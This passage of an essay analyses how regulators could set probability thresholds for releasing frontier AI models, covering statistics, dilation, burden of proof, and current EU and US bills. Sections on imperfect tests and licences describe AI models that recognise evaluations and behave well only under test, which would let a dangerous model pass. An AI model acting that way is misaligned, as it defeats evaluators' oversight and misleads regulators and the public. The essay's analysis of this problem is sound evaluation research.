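In the running example, the upper end of p falls to θ once the upper end for the safeguards drops from 0.1 to 0.01. The number of clean trials this takes depends on how the regulator treats the original range of 0.01 to 0.1.

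| Method | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| Original range as limits on the mean of f, s = 2 | 18 |
| Original range as limits on the mean of f, s = 10 | 90 |
| Original range ignored, s = 2 | 198 |
| Original range ignored, rule of three | 299 |
| Original range ignored, s = 10 | 990 |
| Every distribution on the original range | no number is enough |

Eighteen trials seem far too few to justify releasing a model that might cause a catastrophe, but a company that can automate trials could run even 990 without much difficulty. A bigger obstacle is that every row of the table assumes the trials are independent and represent what capable attackers would do.

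### Tests that differ from real attacks

Suppose evaluators run 1,000 trials, using 20 attack methods with 50 slightly different wordings each. If the wording hardly matters, they have only about 20 independent trials. With s = 2, the upper end for f is then 2 ÷ 22, or about 0.09, rather than the 0.002 that 1,000 independent trials would give.

Real attackers also choose their methods after seeing what fails. If f is 0.001 per attempt and attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. An attacker who learns from each failure may do better, and can share a successful method with others.

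Some AI models can also recognise when evaluators are testing them. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, a clean result doesn't show how it would behave in real use. The example below uses invented figures to show how even a small chance of such behaviour limits what a Bayesian can learn.

| Possibility | Prior probability | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in real use |
|---|---|---|---|
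| Sound safeguards | 0.50 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Weak safeguards | 0.45 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weak safeguards, but the model recognises tests | 0.05 | 0 | 0.1 |

At first, the mean failure rate in real use is about 0.05. After 100 clean trials it falls to 0.011, because ordinary weak safeguards would almost certainly have failed by then. But after 1,000 clean trials it rises to 0.022. Sound safeguards would probably have failed at least once in 1,000 trials, so a perfect record makes it more likely that the model recognises the tests. More of the same tests can't solve this problem, so the evaluators would need trials that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or an independent way to detect whether it recognises the tests.

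Imperfect observations cause an even worse problem for the imprecise Dirichlet model. Piatti and colleagues proved that the model learns nothing if every recorded result could be wrong, however small the chance of error. If the software that grades the trials has a one in a million chance of recording a failure as a success, the upper end for f stays at 1 no matter how many successes it records. This is because the model's set of priors includes some with nearly all their weight on values of f close to 1. Under the most extreme of these, it is more likely that all the records are wrong than that the safeguards work.

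Such a small error rate would hardly change the conclusions of an ordinary Bayesian or of someone using Thomas and Houssineau's rule. Piatti and colleagues conclude that statisticians should start from assumptions that are weak but stronger than near-ignorance. A regulator could apply this by requiring evidence for a limit on f before the trials begin, for example from attacks on similar safeguards in real use.

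### When new evidence widens a range

Under the generalised Bayes rule, learning a test's result can also widen the range of probabilities, whatever the result is. This is called dilation. Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman published the first systematic study of it in 1993.

If you toss a fair coin and a second coin with an unknown bias, the probability that they match is exactly 1/2, whatever the bias, because the fair coin is equally likely to agree or disagree with the other. If you then see that the fair coin landed heads, the coins match only if the second one also landed heads, and the probability of that could be anything from 0 to 1. Seeing tails would have given the same range. This widening is called dilation. *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* (2021) treats dilation and belief inertia as the two best-known problems with updating credal sets.

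A regulator could encounter dilation when using a test that nobody has validated. Suppose exactly 10% of models of a certain type have a hidden flaw, and a new test flags half of all models of that type. If nobody knows how the flags relate to the flaw, the probability that a model is both flawed and flagged can be anywhere from 0 to 10%, by the Fréchet bounds. Dividing by the 50% chance of being flagged gives a probability of 0 to 20% that a flagged model is flawed. The range for an unflagged model is the same, so either test result replaces an exact 10% with a range of 0 to 20%.

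Pedersen and Wheeler reply in *Demystifying Dilation* that dilation can occur only if the evidence leaves open some dependence between the two events. If the regulator knew that the flags were independent of the flaw, the probability would stay at 10%. On this view, the wider range correctly describes what the regulator doesn't know about the test.

Gong and Meng add that some combinations of values from the two ranges are impossible, which is hidden when the ranges are read separately. If 20% of flagged models have the flaw, then no unflagged model has it, since the overall rate is 10%. They also think how serious dilation is depends on what a range means. Someone who uses it to estimate a true value should worry if every result makes it wider, but for someone who uses it as a pair of buying and selling prices, a wider range only means accepting fewer bets.

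Other writers would change the updating rule. The philosopher Henry Kyburg always used the most precise estimate available, which here would be the original 10%. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) looks for rules that narrow ranges. But Gong and Meng object that if a range would become narrower whatever the result, the assessor could have narrowed it before running the test. Pedersen and Wheeler's reply seems the most useful for a regulator because it identifies a remedy, which is to find out how the test relates to the flaw.

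### Plans that a regulator later abandons

Dilation becomes costly when it changes a decision. Suppose releasing the model brings a benefit of 1, and releasing a flawed one costs 8. Before the test, a release is worth

1 − 8 × 0.1 = 0.2

Withholding the model is worth 0, so the regulator plans to release it. Under the worst-case rule, releasing it is also the best plan if the regulator will see the test result. Releasing the model regardless of the result is worth 0.2, while releasing it only if the test doesn't flag it could be worth as little as 0.5 − 8 × 0.1 = −0.3.

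After the test, however, the highest probability of a flaw is 0.2 whether or not the test flagged the model. A release could be worth as little as 1 − 8 × 0.2 = −0.6, so the regulator withholds the model after either result. The regulator abandons the best plan although nothing unexpected has happened, which is called dynamic inconsistency.

A regulator who foresaw this would give up as much as 0.2 to avoid seeing the result. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with a familiar Bayesian result that free information is worth having before a final decision. That result is an advantage of using a single probability. With sets of probabilities, a company might avoid a new test that could only make its model harder to approve, and a rival could block a release by publishing an uninformative test.

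One reply is to choose a whole plan in advance and keep to it. With a single probability, this leads to the same actions as deciding step by step, but with a credal set it may not. Pedersen and Wheeler accuse Elga of confusing the two approaches in the objection about bets offered one after another. A regulator who commits to a plan avoids the inconsistency, but must then release the model even though the current worst case is −0.6. That decision could be very hard to defend after an accident.

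Validating the test avoids the difficulty in this example. Suppose research shows that the test flags 80% of flawed models. The probability of a flaw is then 0.08 ÷ 0.5 = 0.16 for a flagged model and 0.02 ÷ 0.5 = 0.04 for an unflagged one. Releasing a flagged model is worth −0.28, and releasing an unflagged one 0.68. The regulator can plan to release the model only if the test doesn't flag it, and will still want to follow that plan once the result arrives. The plan is worth 0.5 × 0.68 = 0.34, more than the 0.2 from releasing without the test.

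### Reviewing the threshold at each release

The choice of s or of a prior matters less as data accumulate. In *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, Stewart and Nielsen say that Bayesians use this to answer the charge that priors are too subjective, but they also cite the reply that the short run is often of greater interest. Frontier AI testing may never get past the short run, because each new model makes some of the earlier test evidence out of date.

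| Clean trials | Upper end for f, s = 2 | Upper end for f, s = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.0002 | 0.001 |

A regulator who reviews a model at each release must decide how much the trials of its predecessor should count. Counting them in full assumes that the new model is no easier to attack, while ignoring them wastes evidence if the safeguards have hardly changed. A compromise is to count each old trial as a fraction of a new one. If 1,000 clean trials of the old model count for a tenth each, they amount to 100 trials, and with s = 2 the new model's interval starts with an upper end of about 0.02. The fraction should depend on how much has changed, and new capabilities such as recognising tests would be a reason to set it to zero.

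Before the company runs its tests, the regulator should set s and this fraction and specify which tests count. Tests whose relation to real harm is unknown should lead to further research before they change the calculated range. An alarming result from such a test can still justify a delay while evaluators find out what it means.

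## Whether such a trigger can be written into law and enforced

A regulator can fix its calculation rules before testing begins only if the law gives it that power. The law must also settle which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, and legislators usually do this by assigning the burden of proof. Two rules with the same threshold, such as "withhold the model unless harm is ruled out" and "block the model only if harm is shown", can lead to opposite verdicts on the same evidence.

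### Which end of the range a rule tests

If the law requires harm to be ruled out, the company has to show that its model is within the limit. The regulator then looks at the plausibility that p exceeds θ, which is the total weight of evidence that doesn't contradict that claim. If the law requires harm to be shown, the government has to establish that the model exceeds the limit, and the regulator looks at the belief that p exceeds θ, which is the total weight of evidence that implies the claim. With a plain interval, the regulator compares the upper end with θ in the first case and the lower end in the second.

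| Evidence in the running example | Harm must be ruled out | Harm must be shown |
|---|---|---|
| Crude range | withhold (upper end 0.01) | release (lower end 0.0000001) |
| Graded evidence | withhold (plausibility 0.4) | release (belief 0) |

No assessor can exclude every oversight, so courts could hardly apply "ruled out" literally. The law needs a cut-off for it, such as the limit of 0.05 on plausibility mentioned earlier, and another for "shown". Lawyers call such a cut-off the standard of proof, which is separate from the burden of proof.

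With a single probability, the burden of proof matters only if the standard of proof is demanding. Suppose an assessor gives a 40% chance that p exceeds θ and a 60% chance that it doesn't. If the standard is "more likely than not", the company can prove compliance and the government can't prove a breach, so the model passes regardless of who has the burden. If the standard is 95%, neither can prove its case, so whoever has the burden loses.

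When assessors report ranges, the burden of proof can decide the case under any standard of proof. For the crude range, the belief that the model complies and the belief that it exceeds the limit are both 0, so neither the company nor the government can prove its case, and whichever bears the burden loses. A legislature that allows ranges therefore has to assign the burden more carefully than one that requires a single probability.

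### What current laws and bills say

None of the texts below mentions belief or plausibility, so matching them to one end of a range is a matter of interpretation.

The EU's Code of Practice, a voluntary way for AI providers to comply with the AI Act, comes closest to requiring that harm be ruled out. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories may proceed with a model only if they have determined that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must give the Commission's AI Office a detailed justification and include a safety margin that allows for uncertain assessments and for safeguards that users might circumvent. A signatory whose estimate straddles its own limit should therefore not proceed. This puts the burden on the company, but each signatory also writes its own criteria and may express its estimates as a range, a probability distribution or a word such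 as "moderate".

The Code's strictest phrase is in its first recital, which recognises that signatories will often need state-of-the-art methods "unless systemic risk can be conclusively ruled out" with simpler ones. This is a plausibility test, but a company that cannot rule out the risk only has to use better methods.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure, and neither sets a probability above which a company must withhold a model. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, both states require companies to publish test summaries, safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. A California State Assembly committee described SB 53 as "very light-touch". *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills by the think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding proposals failed and that the ones that passed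 mirror what companies already do.

Anthropic has also circulated a draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government could block a model only if the risk is foreseeable and imminent and involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The risk must also come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to make the case in a federal court, so the trigger is a belief test with the burden on the government. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) adds that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators.

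The draft gives figures for how severe the harm must be but not for how likely, so a judge would have to supply θ. The word "imminent" doesn't set a probability, because it concerns timing. A model with a p of 0.01 a year would be at ten times θ, but a judge might not call an event expected once a century imminent. The text may still change. *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models* (Rijo, 2026) describes it as visibly unfinished, with some time limits and penalties still blank.

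A rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), uses an expected-value test. Under the bill, mitigation of catastrophic risk is acceptable if it is adequate to ensure that a model's benefits outweigh that risk, considering the probability and size of both. With the crude range, where a release was worth anything from −9 to almost 1, the benefits outweigh the risk at the top end but not at the bottom. The words "adequate to ensure" suggest using the pessimistic end, but a company could argue for any other value in the range. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, objects that the bill leaves this cost-benefit analysis to companies with a strong incentive to release. The bill would also give the government a separate emergency power, which the Foundation for American Innovation says would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent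 catastrophic risk.

### Safeguards on suspicion

Companies have already applied plausibility tests to themselves. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards to prevent it from helping users with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic had not established that the model had crossed the relevant capability threshold, but it could not clearly rule this out as it had for earlier models. Two months later OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Both decisions concerned what a model could do, so neither company needed an estimate of p.

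The framework that Anthropic publishes to comply with SB 53 also sorts models into capability tiers, but the company has proposed a different test for governments. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) suggests that an agency could act if a risk assessment or an independent evaluation "found" that a model poses a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with its safeguards. One optional limit would stop the agency from acting on its own view of the risk.

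| Text or decision | Who has to show what | Closest test | If the test goes against the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | company: risk is acceptable | plausibility | company adds safeguards or doesn't proceed |
| Company decisions of 2025 | company: capability is absent | plausibility | company adds safeguards |
| FRONTIER Act's definition | company, at first: benefits outweigh risk | expected value | company improves its mitigation |
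| Anthropic's draft bill | government: risk is foreseeable and imminent | belief | court suspends the model |

There is a good reason to demand more proof for a harsher measure. Little is lost by adding safeguards if the danger turns out to be imaginary, whereas a ban could deprive the public of a useful model. One could still suspect Anthropic of choosing whichever test suits it, and Hashim thinks the draft puts the company's business interests first. A law could use plausibility to trigger testing and safeguards, and require stronger evidence before stopping a release. In the graded evidence, a plausibility of 0.4 would then be enough to demand safeguards, but a belief of 0 would not support a permanent ban.

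According to Rijo, Anthropic's draft would let a court initially suspend a model for 45 days. A mistaken order of that length would delay a product by about six weeks, so it would make sense to require weaker evidence for it than for a permanent order. The requirement of an imminent risk instead limits even short suspensions to the clearest cases.

### Licences that deter unsafe companies

A regulator could also avoid arguing over each model by making it unprofitable to offer an unsafe one. Singh and colleagues study a regulator that charges companies an entry fee and lets them choose a licence whose value depends on how their model performs in tests. The regulator wants every company with a non-compliant model to expect a loss and stay out, and every company with a compliant one to expect a profit and enter.

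Suppose the rule requires safeguards to fail in fewer than 10% of attacks. The fee is $9 million, and the licence is worth $10 million if the safeguards hold in one trial attack and nothing if they fail. (These numbers are invented.) A company whose safeguards fail 5% of the time expects

0.95 × $10 million = $9.5 million

and enters. One whose safeguards fail 20% of the time expects $8 million and stays out. At exactly 10%, the licence is worth no more than the fee.

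Singh and colleagues prove that a scheme with both properties exists if and only if the non-compliant evidence distributions form a credal set. A model's evidence distribution gives the probability of each test result. For these distributions to form a credal set, any random mixture of two non-compliant models must also be non-compliant, and the set must include its boundary.

The "only if" part holds because a licence's expected value for a mixture of two models is the weighted average of its expected values for each. If no licence is worth more than the fee to a company offering either model, none is worth more than the fee to a company offering the mixture. A scheme that deters companies from offering either model therefore also deters them from offering the mixture, even if the rule allows the mixture.

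Singh and colleagues prove the "if" part using a standard theorem of geometry. When the forbidden set is closed and convex, each compliant distribution has a flat boundary that separates it from all the forbidden ones. The regulator can turn each boundary into a licence that is worth more than the fee only on the compliant side. In the example, the 10% failure rate is such a boundary.

In this theorem, the credal set describes what the rule forbids, not anyone's uncertainty about p. A cap on one ordinary probability also produces a credal set, so the result doesn't favour imprecise probability as a way to state risk. But it does restrict how a regulator can combine several limits.

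### Two harms with separate caps

Suppose a test attack can end with the model helping a biological attack, helping a cyberattack or doing neither. The model breaches the rule if its rate of either kind of failure is 0.001 or higher.

| Service | Biological | Cyber | Sum | Separate caps | Cap of 0.001 on the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.0015 | 0 | 0.0015 | refuse | refuse |
| Model B | 0 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 | refuse | refuse |
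| A and B alternating | 0.00075 | 0.00075 | 0.0015 | pass | refuse |
| Model C | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0012 | pass | refuse |

A company that can't get a licence for A or B could send each request to one of them at random. The combined service meets both caps, although neither model has become safer. The forbidden set contains A and B but not their mixture, so it isn't convex, and no scheme of licences can enforce the separate caps exactly. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated company mixed three forbidden distributions in the same way. It got a licence from a regulator that tested against each one separately, but not from one that also tested against their mixtures.

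They suggest that a regulator with such a rule should forbid the convex hull, the smallest convex set containing everything the rule already forbids. In this example, the hull is the set of all services whose two rates sum to 0.001 or more. A cap on the sum therefore closes the gap, but it also rules out Model C, which satisfies both original caps.

Whether refusing C is a real loss depends on why the caps were separate. If the two harms are equally bad, the regulator should have capped their total rate from the start, and under C that total is 0.0012. If one harm is worse, a cap on a weighted sum, such as expected deaths, also produces a credal set. This supports Koessler and colleagues' argument for measuring different dangers in the same unit. Separate caps make more sense when the harms fall on different people and legislators don't want to trade one group's safety for another's.

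The theorem creates a problem for cautious rules. Suppose two experts interpret the same tests differently, one measuring risk by the rate of biological failures and the other by the rate of cyber failures. A regulator who blocks a model if either figure is too high is applying the two separate caps again, so the company can alternate between A and B. If the regulator blocks a model only when both figures are too high, the forbidden set is convex, but A and B both pass even if the company doesn't alternate between them. A linear pool of the two figures also gives a convex set, but with equal weights the cap would have to be 0.00075 or lower to refuse A and B.

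### What the theorem assumes

Singh and colleagues assume that the regulator sees only a model's behaviour, and that a licence can't be worth more than a fixed maximum. They also assume that each company knows the evidence distribution of its own model and compares the expected value of the best licence with the fee, and that a company's results don't depend on what other companies do.

Several of these assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. A company may not know how often its safeguards would fail against methods nobody has tried. It may also accept an expected loss to avoid falling behind a rival. The scheme works only through incentives, so it cannot physically stop such a company.

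The fee and the value of a licence also determine how strict the tests have to be. If the fee is $100 million and a licence is worth $10 billion, a non-compliant model must have at most a 1% chance of passing, since a better chance would make applying profitable on average. In an experiment with programs that classify pictures of birds, the maximum value was 250 and the fee 15, so the limit was 6%. The non-compliant program relied on the background of the picture and never earned back its fee. This result is encouraging, but pictures of birds are plentiful and the right answers are known.

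The most serious limitation is that regulators can use licences to enforce a cap on test results but not on p, the probability of catastrophe. Evaluators can observe thousands of trial attacks, but they have no comparable sample of catastrophes from which to estimate p. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would therefore earn a valuable licence even if its p were high.

Regulators can also look beyond a model's behaviour. Under the EU Code, signatories give independent evaluators free access to the version of a model with the fewest safeguards and to any written reasoning it produces. This may reveal a danger that isn't visible in the finished product.

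### Shrinking and inflating ranges

The wording of a trigger also affects what companies want to find out. If the government has to show harm, a company benefits from a low lower end, and ignorance provides one. Suppose the evidence puts the lower limits for the three steps of the running example at 0.05 for an attempt, 0.5 for the safeguards failing and 0.1 for success at scale. The lower end of p is then

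0.05 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0025

so the whole range is above θ and the government can block the model. If the company never runs the study behind the third limit, that limit falls back to 0.001, and the lower end of p drops to 0.000025. The government loses its case because the company skipped a study.

A company that must rule out harm has a reason to run more tests, but also to choose easy ones and overstate what they show. Opponents of the model have a reason to exaggerate the risk, since a frightening scenario can raise the upper end of the probability range even with no evidence behind it.

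Companies can also choose lenient assessors, which Anthropic calls "evaluator shopping". Suppose each evaluator has an independent 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous model. A company that can consult five of them and publish only the best report has a chance of

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

of getting a clearance. If an agency assigns one evaluator at random, the chance stays at 10%. Anthropic's framework suggests rating evaluators and assigning the best ones at random, particularly when the stakes are high. Its draft bill is weaker here. Hashim notes that evaluators could certify themselves, and quotes Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, who expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price.

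The FRONTIER Act would require evaluators to hold a licence, which they could lose if models they had verified turned out to be unsafe. An evaluator could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This would discourage false reassurance, but would give evaluators a reason to list every conceivable defect and to widen their ranges.

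A regulator can discourage both kinds of distortion by checking earlier ranges against later results. Under the Code, a safety margin should already take into account the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If a company predicted that outside testers would break its safeguards in 1% to 3% of attempts and the testers succeeded in 12%, the regulator could widen the company's next range. Such checks work for safeguards and capabilities, which testers can measure within months, but they can't directly correct a claim about how often catastrophes happen.

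The law can penalise missing studies directly. Anthropic's framework would let an agency act if a company failed to publish a required report, or if the evaluator had too little time or access for a proper evaluation. The agency would then not have to prove anything about p, so the company couldn't benefit from keeping the range for p wide.

### Dividing the burden of proof

Since governments hold most of the intelligence about attackers, it would be fairer to divide the burden by step. Suppose the government publishes its own upper limit of 0.1 a year for an attempt by a capable attacker. The company can then keep the upper end of p at or below θ by showing that an attempt gets past the safeguards and succeeds at scale with a probability of at most

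0.001 ÷ 0.1 = 0.01

With the crude evidence, the corresponding figure is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, so the company would have to reduce it tenfold. It could do this with better safeguards or with evidence that attacks usually fail at a later stage.

The government would have to defend its figure too. Otherwise, an agency could choose a very high figure because it wanted to stop a model, or a very low one because it was under commercial pressure. If the agency had to use the same figure for every company and publish it before applications arrived, it would find it harder to favour any company. Secret intelligence may prevent the agency from publishing its reasons, but a court or an independent panel could review them in private.

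Courts also need instructions to weigh the harm from both possible mistakes, blocking a safe model and allowing a dangerous one. Hashim reports that under Anthropic's draft, the court must consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on the market. A judge who follows the draft literally would therefore weigh only the harm from blocking, which includes a definite commercial loss, even after the government has met a demanding burden of proof.

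### Certainty and revision

Companies can reasonably ask to know in advance what they must show. Words such as "acceptable", "significant" and "imminent" give them little guidance, and two judges could apply them differently to the same model. A numerical threshold such as θ = 0.001 provides certainty only if different assessors would reach similar estimates of p, and earlier examples produced means on both sides of θ from the same evidence. To make the result predictable, the law would also have to specify how assessors combine experts' judgments, which end of a range counts and which tests they may use.

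Some of these rules will become outdated much faster than others. Legislators can put the burden of proof, θ and the pessimism weight into a statute, since these don't depend on the latest model. An agency can then set the list of accepted tests and the limits for each step by regulation and revise them regularly. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this division. It has an official set minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. Hashim criticises Anthropic's draft for taking the opposite approach. The draft would override state laws on frontier AI without ever allowing the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so every correction would need a new act of Congress.
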